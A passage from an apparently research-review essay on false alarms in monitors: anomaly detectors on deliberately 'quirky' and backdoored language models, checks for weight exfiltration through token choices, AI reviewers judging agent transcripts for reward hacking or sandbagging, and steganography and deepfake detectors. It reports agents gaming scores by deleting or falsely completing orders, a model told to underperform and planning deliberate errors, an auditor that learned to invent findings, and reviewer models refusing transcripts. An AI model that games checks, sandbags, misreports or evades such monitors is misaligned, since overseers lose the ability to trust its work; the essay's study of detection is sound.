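Ganguly and colleagues report a much more encouraging result for their detector, T3, which measures how closely a prompt's nearest neighbours match those of safe prompts. T3 uses three programs to turn each text into numbers. They fitted it only to safe English text and report that it works consistently in more than 14 languages. At 95% recall on one collection of offensive posts, its false-positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

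But their false-positive test does not check for the problem that Feng and colleagues found. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the safe ones were always held-out examples from T3's own collection of safe text. If the harmful examples are in Swahili and the safe ones are in English, a detector that flags all Swahili and no English will get a perfect score. The test therefore shows that T3 flags harmful text in other languages, but not that it passes harmless text in those languages.

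Ganguly and colleagues also report that their method made 75% fewer mistaken refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that seem harmful. This is better evidence about false alarms, but only those caused by alarming subjects, not by unfamiliar languages.

### "Quirky" models

Other researchers have trained models to misbehave under known conditions to check whether a detector flags the misbehaviour. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake if it mentions Bob. On addition problems that mention Bob, for example, the model accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high. When asked whether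 a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, it answers according to whether the city is east or west of Greenwich.

They used the models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal to flag a model when it reaches an answer in an unusual way. They trained a probe on each layer to tell true answers from false ones, and used the probes' outputs as features. They fitted a Mahalanobis detector to these features on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. With the best probes, the average AUROC was 0.95. It was 0.99 or higher for arithmetic, but 0.79 for questions about book authors and 0.83 for science questions. On those two subjects, the models had not learned to answer very differently for Alice and Bob.

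A detector with a high AUROC here can still raise many false alarms. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 3, her hard questions between 5 and 7, and Bob's hard questions between 8 and 10. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold set on the easy questions would flag every hard question, including Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason. A real monitor could have the same problem if its developers can only verify a model's answers to easy questions.

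#### Why no detector worked on every task

The detector had been fitted only to prompts containing "Alice", so it could have flagged "Bob" as an unfamiliar word without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names, and tested their detectors on names that were not in the normal data. For one model, Mistral 7B, detection improved only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and stayed the same or got worse on every other task.

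The tests covered many combinations of features and scores on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some features were activations, and others were estimates of how much each part of the model had affected its answer. The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether an item lies in a sparser area than its nearest neighbours. The table shows the average AUROC across the detectors.

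| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |

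The detectors worked well on arithmetic with both models, but on the other tasks they performed close to chance with Llama. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hemispheres, science questions or sentence implications, so there was little misbehaviour to find on those tasks. The detectors also failed on populations and reviews, where Llama had learned to treat the two groups differently.

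Mistral had the opposite problem on modular addition. It had barely learned to make Bob's mistakes, yet the detectors separated the two groups of prompts with an average AUROC of 0.878. They were presumably reacting to some other difference between the prompts. If so, a monitor that used these detectors could raise alarms when the model was behaving normally.

A harmless shift in the data may also have hurt the detectors' performance on the science questions. The right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. All the hard questions therefore differed from the normal data, whichever name they contained, and this may have obscured the difference the detectors were supposed to find. However, the population questions had a similar shift, and the detectors did well on them with Mistral.

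Johnston and colleagues also found that no detector worked well when Alice's and Bob's activations overlapped heavily. Switching to a different score rarely helped. Results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so using one activation-based monitor to check another may help little. Detectors based on how parts of the model affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors did not improve performance.

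Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful in low-stakes settings, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

#### A newer approach

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights instead of measuring distances between activations. They record how each change affects the model's performance on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the two rise and fall together, the model is probably processing the new input in the same way as the trusted examples. Otherwise, the method flags the input.

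Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors that they or others had planted in models. For language models, its AUROC was consistently above 0.98, even when the backdoors were designed to leave activations looking normal. But ordinary misbehaviour may not involve a mechanism as distinct as a planted backdoor. The method also detected images from outside the training distribution, which they count as a success. Such images can be harmless, so the method might well give false alarms on benign artifacts too.

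### Numerical noise in output checks

Some monitors check for tampering by rerunning a prompt on a trusted computer and comparing the result with what the original server returned. They have to allow for rounding differences between computers that haven't been tampered with.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the trusted computer can reuse. One common method adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the highest total. Suppose "large" has a score of 5.00 and "big" has 5.10, and their random numbers are 0.30 and 0.19. The totals are 5.30 and 5.29, so the trusted computer picks "large". If rounding on the original server raised the score for "big" by 0.02, that server would pick "big" instead.

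Karvonen and colleagues measure the gap between the trusted computer's choice and the token the server returned. Here the gap is 0.01, which could easily be rounding. If the server had returned a word with a total of 2.10, the gap would be 3.20, which rounding is unlikely to explain. They average the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens and can reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens.

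Deciding which differences to accept is hard. Running the model Qwen3-30B-A3B with different but legitimate software produced differences about as large as storing part of its working memory at lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues left this software out of their main set of honest systems because including it would have hidden that loss of precision, which they wanted to detect. As a result, an honest company using the software could be accused of cheating. They say that users have to decide for themselves what to tolerate. They also suggest a simpler approach, in which users pick a small deliberate change that they would accept and flag only systems that deviate by more.

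Whether a flag is false also depends on what the monitor is for. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a monitor for detecting servers that leak a model's weights through the model's choice of words. The monitor also flags software bugs. Those flags are false alarms for someone looking for theft, but they are useful to the engineers who run the service. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such bug at Anthropic that put Thai and Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

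#### Checking many responses

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured how often the original and repeated outputs differ without any tampering. They compared 250 responses from each of four models.

| Model | Tokens that differed | Responses with a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
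| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. Rounding may occasionally change which parts a token goes through, and so have a larger effect on these models. Four models are too few to confirm this.

A monitor that flagged every difference would be useless, since it would flag up to 87% of honest responses. The 2025 paper's rule classifies a token as dangerous only if it is both unlikely given the seed and low in the model's own ranking. The paper reports results at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The 250 responses from each model contained between about 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, so if 0.01% of tokens caused a false alarm, each set would produce about 5 to 11 false alarms.

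Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested for this problem by raising an alarm at the first token flagged as dangerous. For each model, they simulated 1,000 streams of 250 honest responses, and at least 98.4% of the streams produced a false alarm. The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine results over time, so this was a harsh way to apply its rule.

Their own monitor accumulates evidence from whole responses, using the same betting principle as the test by Richter and colleagues. It first uses 125 honest responses to estimate an upper limit on how often a suspicious difference occurs. Suppose the limit is 20%. The monitor could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.8 after each response with a suspicious difference and by 0.8 after each one without. If suspicious differences occur 20% of the time, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. If they become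 more common, the stake tends to grow. The full monitor averages seven such stakes, each for a different size of gap, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

In theory, this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs. In the test, the monitor raised no false alarms in the honest streams. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues created the 1,000 streams for each model by repeatedly sampling the same 250 responses, so the result is much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate periods of use would be. The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration.

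## Laboratory tests of AI reviewers on honest failures

An anomaly detector can pick out an unusual session, but someone still has to judge whether anything went wrong in it. Developers often give this job to a language model because people don't have time to read every transcript. The model's own false alarms then affect which sessions people review.

These AI reviewers read a transcript along with a written description of some kind of misbehaviour, and usually return a score for how suspicious the session is. They are not anomaly detectors, because they aren't fitted to normal data and don't measure how unusual a session is.

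An unfamiliar file format may matter less to an AI reviewer than to an anomaly detector, but honest failures can easily mislead the reviewer. In an honest failure, an agent tries to do its task and gets it wrong. This can look like reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. In both cases the agent may report success when the work is not done. An anomaly detector will probably send the reviewer many honest failures, because error messages and abandoned attempts make a session unusual.

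### Different behaviour behind the same score

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test to distinguish hacking from honest failure. An agent has to check fictional orders against delivery records and write down how much of each order arrived. It can see its score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them.

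In an example with six orders, three agents all get a perfect score with only half of the work done correctly.

| What the agent did | Score | Orders correct | Score after undoing the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, with mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Checked three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Checked three orders and removed the other three | 100% | 50% | 50% |

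The last column shows how Kezendirane distinguishes cheating from failure. A program replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the simulator, then restores any removed orders or clears any unsupported completion marks. If the score drops, the trick had inflated it. Reviewers were meant to flag every attempted trick, even if it did not raise the score.

The reviewers were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. As agents on ten trial tasks, Gemini completed nine, the 8B model two and the 3B model none.

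Kezendirane varied how much the reviewers could see. The smallest view contained only the task and the agent's final report. The next added a log of every action and its result, and the fullest also listed facts computed from the log, such as whether a removed order had belonged to the task. Kezendirane also varied the prompt. Under a narrow prompt, only the two tricks it described counted as manipulation. A broad prompt covered any action that raised the score without real progress.

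Before collecting the data, Kezendirane set a pass mark. A reviewer had to achieve an AUROC of at least 0.70 in separating attempts from honest failures with inflated scores, and flag at most 20% of all honest failures. The table shows the results when reviewers had the fullest view, on sessions in which Llama 3.1 8B was the agent.

| Reviewer and prompt | Attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
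|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, narrow | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3B, broad | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B, narrow | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, broad | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini, narrow | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini, broad | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

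With the narrow prompt, the 8B model caught nearly every attempt but also flagged 57% of the honest failures. Of its 37 flags, 24 were false, even though about a quarter of the sessions contained an attempt. The broad prompt eliminated the false alarms but also most of the catches. Only Gemini passed, with both prompts.

Gemini's result is encouraging but imprecise. With only 14 attempts, the 95% interval for its AUROC with the broad prompt runs from 0.66 to 0.93. One false alarm in 35 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 15%, which would produce many false alarms if most sessions reaching the reviewer were honest failures.

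The last row shows the results for a simple program that looks for the two tricks. Its success is unsurprising because it uses the same definitions as the labels, but it shows that finding these tricks doesn't require a language model. An AI reviewer is more useful for tricks that no rule covers.

Giving a reviewer more evidence didn't always help. When Kezendirane added the computed facts to the log, the 8B model with the narrow prompt caught three more attempts, but it also flagged 20 honest failures, up from 10. Of ten scripted sessions in which the agent did everything right, the model flagged none with the log alone and seven with the extra facts. The facts were accurate and nearly decisive, so the model evidently wasn't using them properly. Gemini's false alarms didn't increase with the extra facts, but it caught fewer attempts.

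### What set off the small reviewer

Kezendirane tested whether the 8B model was reacting to inflated scores, as the table might suggest, on a larger set of sessions with Llama 3.2 3B as the agent. The set included 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, but only four attempts at the two tricks. With the narrow prompt and the fullest view, the 8B model flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes. Even if it caught all four attempts, 116 of its 120 flags on these sessions would be false.

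In 160 of the 162 failures, the agent's score was lower than its real progress because it had done some of the work correctly but not marked it complete, so an inflated score could not have justified suspicion. The 8B model seems to have flagged ordinary work at a high rate, and failed work somewhat more often.

Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Laksh Advani of agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. On one benchmark, no AI reviewer distinguished false claims from honest failures with an AUROC above 0.65, and on another the best reached 0.54. The reviewers relied on superficial cues, such as a confident closing message or the number of actions, instead of checking what the agent had changed.

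Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither prompt mentioned, in which the agent adds orders from outside the task and completes them to raise its score. The test used 25 scripted sessions with this trick and 25 honest ones with the same number of unfinished orders. Gemini flagged none of the 25 sessions with the trick, even under the broad prompt, which should have covered it. Most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it did not classify them as manipulation.

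With the log alone, the 8B model flagged all 25 sessions with the trick and none of the honest ones, but all 25 of its explanations were wrong. They described the agent as removing required orders, when it had added extra ones. A person who checked would find no removal and might well dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm. With the extra facts, the 8B model also flagged 15 of the 25 honest sessions.

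With the broad prompt and the log, Gemini wrongly flagged 7 of these 25 honest sessions (28%), compared with 3 of the 35 earlier honest failures (9%). The 28% rate is above Kezendirane's 20% limit, but it is not an estimate for honest failures in general, because all 25 sessions followed the same script, with two wrong entries and everything marked complete. The difference between the two groups suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the agent failed.

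### Reviewing the work of real agents

Kezendirane's task is artificial, and its agents are weak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested AI reviewers on more realistic work using MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts it released in October 2025. In the transcripts, agents based on 21 models attempt software and research tasks. The reviewers scored transcripts from 0 to 10 for either reward hacking or sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

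METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best AI reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If 1% of runs involved reward hacking, there would be nearly six false alarms for each case caught.

The test was easier than real use in at least one way. METR compared reward hacking only with runs that people had judged entirely benign, leaving out runs with other questionable behaviour, such as giving up early or trying every possible answer. Those are among the runs a reviewer is most likely to mistake for cheating. METR also tried a harder version that included them, but the 87% and 78% figures come from the easier version.

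The sandbagging was also artificial, because METR found no natural examples of most kinds. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model edit the instruction out of the written reasoning. In one transcript, the agent writes that it wants to look like a weaker model and plans to make some reasoning errors. METR warns that real sandbagging could be much subtler, and that some of it may leave no trace in a transcript. When METR hid the reasoning from the reviewers, they caught less sandbagging but detected reward hacking about as easily as before.

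A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also added a second set of transcripts showing risky behaviour in work for real users. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

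Compared with METR's figures, these results seem better on reward hacking and barely better on sandbagging. They don't show whether false alarms have become rarer, because Hall and Thompson held the false-alarm rate at 5% for the comparison. METR had already concluded that reviewers needed to be much better where people could accept only a few false alarms.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A monitoring system needs a rule for handling refusals. If it sends every refused transcript to a person, each benign one takes as much of that person's time as a false alarm.

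AI reviewers can also be too forgiving. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. They reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Such a reviewer might excuse most honest failures, but also some real misconduct.

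#### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the reviewers they tested are not yet good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate, however, depends on knowing the false-positive rate precisely. If a reviewer has a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f, and flags a share s of all sessions, then the base rate is

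b = (s − f) / (r − f).

Suppose r is 90%, f is 5%, and the reviewer flags 6% of sessions. The formula then gives a base rate of about 1.2%. But if the false-positive rate in use is 4%, the estimate becomes 2.3%, and if it is 6%, the estimate becomes zero. A slightly larger share of honest failures in use than in the laboratory could easily raise the false-positive rate by one percentage point. The method is much more reliable when misbehaviour is common, or when people check a random sample of the flags.

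### Differences between reviewers

Results depend heavily on which model does the reviewing. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public collections of reward hacking and tested six models on 5,021 items from six of those collections. Each model gave the probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

| Reviewer | False-positive rate | AUROC |
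|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 0.960 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 0.962 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 0.936 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9.4% | 0.960 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 0.817 |

GPT-5 Nano raised 16 times as many false alarms as Gemini. Its scores for clean items were spread across the whole range, so a threshold of 50 cut through the middle of them. A higher threshold would help, though its lower AUROC means that it would then miss more hacks than the better models do. Grok ranked items about as well as Gemini but raised four times as many false alarms at the same threshold. (Its provider withdrew Grok before Quan and colleagues could test it on MALT, so the comparison isn't exact.)

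Most of the 5,021 items were short answers to a single question. On MALT and TRACE, the two collections of agent transcripts, the four best models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other items. This was mostly because they missed more hacks, rather than because they raised more false alarms. Their recall fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points.

False alarms changed less, and not in the same direction for every model. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hacks and on clean items, fell by between 11.0 and 16.1 points. Combined with the drop in recall, this implies that the false-positive rate rose by at least 3.8 points for one of the four models and fell by at least 2.7 points for another. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on the agent transcripts than elsewhere because it raised fewer false alarms on them.

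Length is only one possible explanation. The agent transcripts also differed from the other items in their tasks and in the kinds of hack they contained. The reviewers read plain text that didn't label which passages came from the user, the agent or a tool, which could be more confusing in long exchanges. Quan and colleagues excluded items over 32,000 tokens, including more than a quarter of the MALT items, so their results don't cover the longest sessions.

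#### Preparing the transcript

Developers sometimes shorten or filter a transcript before a reviewer reads it. Quan and colleagues tested several ways to do this while keeping the reviewer's instructions the same. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. It lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 and did not change GPT-5 Nano's.

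In another test, a model copied out the most suspicious passages and the reviewer judged only those. This worked fairly well when Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, with an AUROC of 0.958. When GPT-5 Nano chose the passages for Qwen, the AUROC dropped to 0.879. A weak model may leave out the passage that reveals a hack, or the one that explains why an odd action was harmless.

AUROC doesn't show how these changes affect false alarms at a fixed threshold, so a team that changes how it prepares transcripts should probably reset its threshold, as it would after changing the model.

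#### Training a reviewer

Training can make a reviewer better at finding misbehaviour but also teach it bad habits. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models, rather than just read transcripts, and find behaviours they had hidden in those models' instructions. At first they rewarded the auditor for drawing out concerning behaviour or for identifying a hidden behaviour. It learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it had not established.

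Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. They also had to include models with nothing to hide to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. When these models made up half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 on their measure of avoiding false positives, and its investigations of models with hidden behaviours scored higher than those by the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

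However, more training data does not always help on new sources. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of their six collections and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. Its AUROC rose in five cases but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 in the other.

### Errors in the labels

If labellers miss real misconduct, a test will count a correct flag on it as a false alarm. Let e be the share of "benign" items that actually contain misbehaviour, and suppose that the reviewer catches a share r of them. Then

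measured false-positive rate = (1 − e) × f + e × r,

where f is the true rate. With e at 1% and r at 87%, a true rate of 5% would look like 5.8%, which hardly matters. But a true rate of 0.1% would look like almost 1%. Tests of the very low rates needed for rare misbehaviour therefore need extremely clean labels.

METR's contractors and staff read 2,690 of its runs and judged 1,014 of them benign. METR presumed that the other 8,229 runs were benign too, but estimated from the reviewed runs that about 6% of them, or roughly 490, were not. An AI reviewer that made no mistakes could therefore appear to have a 6% false-positive rate on those runs, above the 5% that METR was prepared to accept. For this reason, METR tested its AI reviewers only on the runs that people had read. Hall and Thompson also used METR's human labels.

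Human readers may also have missed some hacks that the AI reviewer caught. A 5% false-positive rate on 1,014 runs labelled benign is about 51 flags, so if ten of these were real hacks, about a fifth of the "false alarms" would be correct. Rereading the 51 runs could check this, but rereading only those runs can only make the reviewer look better, so a fair check would also include a sample of runs it did not flag.

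The way METR found its hacks may also make the reviewers seem better at detecting hacks than they are. METR looked for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and sometimes used an AI classifier, before a person checked each run. Hacks with ordinary scores and no such words are less likely to be in the collection, and are probably harder for an AI reviewer to spot.

The opposite error is to label an honest mistake as misconduct. METR labels a run by what the agent attempted, and acknowledges that this can be a matter of interpretation. Kezendirane's replays show what the agent did, but not why. The 8B agent could complete only two of ten trial tasks, so it may have marked some orders complete out of confusion. Counting only the 12 attempts that raised the score lowers Gemini's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77 with the broad prompt and fullest view, but a confused agent can also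 raise its score by mistake.

Some automatic labels are defined in a way that doesn't separate honest failures from cheating. SpecBench, a test of coding agents that Kezendirane discusses, measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates of an agent's code on visible and hidden tests. SpecBench reports that deliberate cheating is rare and that most of the gap comes from features that don't work together. If this gap were used as the label, a reviewer that correctly excused an honest failure would get a worse score for it.

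Quan and colleagues kept the labels that came with each collection without rechecking them. About three-quarters of their test items come from collections whose labels had no separate check or were checked only by a language model. Many of these labels are probably right, because the creators had asked a model to write both hacked and honest answers. But if the checking model and the reviewer make the same mistake, the test counts it as a correct answer. People had checked the labels in only two of the six collections, MALT and TRACE, and the best reviewers did worst on those two. Their agent transcripts may be harder to judge, or the labels in the other four collections may have made the reviewers look better than they are.

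## Media and security detectors in everyday use

Nobody has labelled the files that a detector scans in everyday use, so someone has to find out afterwards whether each flag was right. In a laboratory test, researchers already know which files they altered.

### A search for hidden messages

In 2001, news reports claimed that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on the web, including on auction sites. In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) tested the claim by downloading more than two million JPEG pictures linked to eBay auctions. They scanned the pictures with Stegdetect, which they had written to find traces of three popular message-hiding programs: JSteg, JPHide and an early version of OutGuess.

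These programs overwrite the last binary digit of many of the rounded numbers in a JPEG file, which can turn a 2 into a 3 or the reverse. Encrypted messages contain about as many ones as zeros, so if a picture has 600 twos and 400 threes, overwriting them all leaves about 500 of each. Stegdetect looks for neighbouring values whose counts are too close to equal.

Before searching pictures from eBay, Provos and Honeyman ran Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera and got no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, the false-positive rate was probably no higher than 0.2%, but this limit applies only to pictures like those photographs. Stegdetect then flagged about 17,000 of the eBay pictures, or roughly 0.8% (the paper also gives the share as "over 1%"). Many of the web pictures were of much lower quality than the camera's, and Stegdetect also flagged some drawings and some paintings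 with plain backgrounds.

To check the flags, Provos and Honeyman used a second program to guess the passwords of any hidden messages. It tried each word in a dictionary and looked for the header that a correct password would reveal. About 60 computers worked through the 15,000 pictures flagged for JPHide. The researchers had planted pictures with known passwords in every batch, and the program opened those but found no genuine message. LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography* describes a later search of a million pictures from Usenet discussion groups. Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of them, and trying 1.8 million words and phrases as passwords again revealed no messages.

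Some flags may still have been correct, because a message with a strong password would have stayed hidden. Provos and Honeyman reply that some users always choose weak passwords, and cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were guessable. If each hidden message had a 25% chance of being opened, the chance of opening none of 11 messages would be 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. On that assumption, probably no more than about ten of the 15,000 flags were correct.

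People who hide messages may choose their passwords more carefully than most. If only 1% of their passwords were guessable, there would have been a 5% chance of opening none of 300 hidden messages. Even with 300 messages, 98% of the flags would have been false. The OutGuess flags are less certain, because so many wrong passwords looked right that guessing could not show which images held messages.

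The search is also weak evidence that the pictures Stegdetect did not flag were free of hidden messages. In tests, Stegdetect missed 15% to 60% of JPHide messages and around 60% of OutGuess messages. Provos and Honeyman preferred this to a high false-positive rate, for the reason Axelsson had given about rare intrusions. They do not report checking any unflagged pictures.

### Deepfakes in circulation

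In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across and doubted. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious files. The rest came from posts on X that other users had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

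Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, reading fact-checkers' articles and looking for visible signs of AI generation. They discarded items they could not classify. When the team leader relabelled a sample, the new labels differed from the originals for 7% to 9% of items, mostly over whether an item was too uncertain to use. Disagreement between "real" and "fake" never exceeded 2.1%.

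The table shows how nine open-source detectors did, compared with the tests in their original papers.

| Detector | Medium | AUROC on original tests | AUROC on circulating media | Authentic items flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 31% | 50% |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 33% | 66% |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 39% | 56% |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 63% | 49% |
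| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 36% | 61% |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 100% | 0% |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 99% | 0.1% |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 83% | 13% |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 22% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the video figures in the table imply a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector whose AUROC falls by 50%, from 1.0 to 0.5, can no longer tell real from fake.

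A detector that flags items at random flags the same share of fakes as of authentic items, so its false-positive rate and miss rate add up to 100%. For seven of the nine detectors, the rates in the last two columns add up to between 93% and 100%, which is little better than random flagging. NPR has the lowest false-positive rate mainly because it seldom flags anything, and UFD misses almost no fakes because it flags nearly everything.

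Commercial detectors did much better. Chandra and colleagues do not give their false-positive rates, but these can be calculated from the other figures. The image detector with the highest AUROC had a recall of 71% and a precision of 99%. With 1,208 fakes, it therefore made about 858 true flags and 9 false ones, and 9 out of 767 authentic images is about 1%. The same calculation gives about 2% and 4% for the next two image detectors, but 21% for the best video detector. It gives about 7% for the best audio detector, but this makes the detector look better than it is, because the labellers had used the verdicts of commercial audio detectors to help decide some of the labels.

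Even 1% is high for a service that checks ordinary uploads. In this collection, 61% of images were fake. If only 1% of images were fake and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would drop from 99% to about 39%. The best video detector's precision would be below 4%.

However, the error rates would probably change. Someone had already found each item suspicious, so the authentic ones may look stranger than most authentic media and cause more false alarms. On the other hand, the labellers removed the items they could not classify, which may have been the hardest.

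Some benign features seemed to reduce the detectors' accuracy. After further training on part of the collection, image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them, and audio detectors were 35% less accurate on silent clips. These figures combine false alarms with missed fakes. Chandra and colleagues separate the two for background music, where the main problem was missed fakes.

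The further training had mixed effects. It cut AASIST's false-positive rate from 63% to 12% and reduced the share of fakes the detector missed. GenConViT's false-positive rate fell from 31% to 17%, but NPR's rose from 22% to 76%, and UFD still flagged everything. Chandra and colleagues suspect that there were too few images to retrain the image detectors properly.

#### Later tests

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report better results on the same collection for a detector from their company, BitMind. The company pays outside participants to supply new fakes and better detectors in an ongoing competition. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 24% of the fake videos. If 1% of videos were fake, about four out of five flags at that setting would be false. BitMind was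 testing its own product, but to its credit it published the 24% figure alongside the more favourable ones.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos of political subjects from social media, including authentic ones that people had wrongly called deepfakes. The best detectors from universities and government had AUROCs of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Paid detectors generally did better than free ones. The authentic images also differed measurably from those in standard test collections, where the images are often sharp portraits of celebrities. Most of the political images had a resolution of 720p or lower, and many were heavily compressed, so a detector's baseline for authentic images could be inaccurate.

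A detector that ranks images well can still perform badly if the developer ships it with a bad threshold. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 detectors on 100 difficult images and found that several separated real from fake well but made poor decisions at their default threshold. The test can't show how common false alarms are, because only 21 of the images were real. A detector that flagged none of those 21 could still have a false-positive rate of 13%.

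New generators make the problem harder. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty detectors on ten generators from the past four years and found that accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76% over time. They argue that no detector can fully solve this by examining content, since a generator can sometimes reproduce an authentic picture exactly. Their method tests only whether any known generator could have produced the picture. A positive result means the picture might be synthetic, but it could also be an authentic picture that a generator can copy.

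#### Two thresholds for the same photographs

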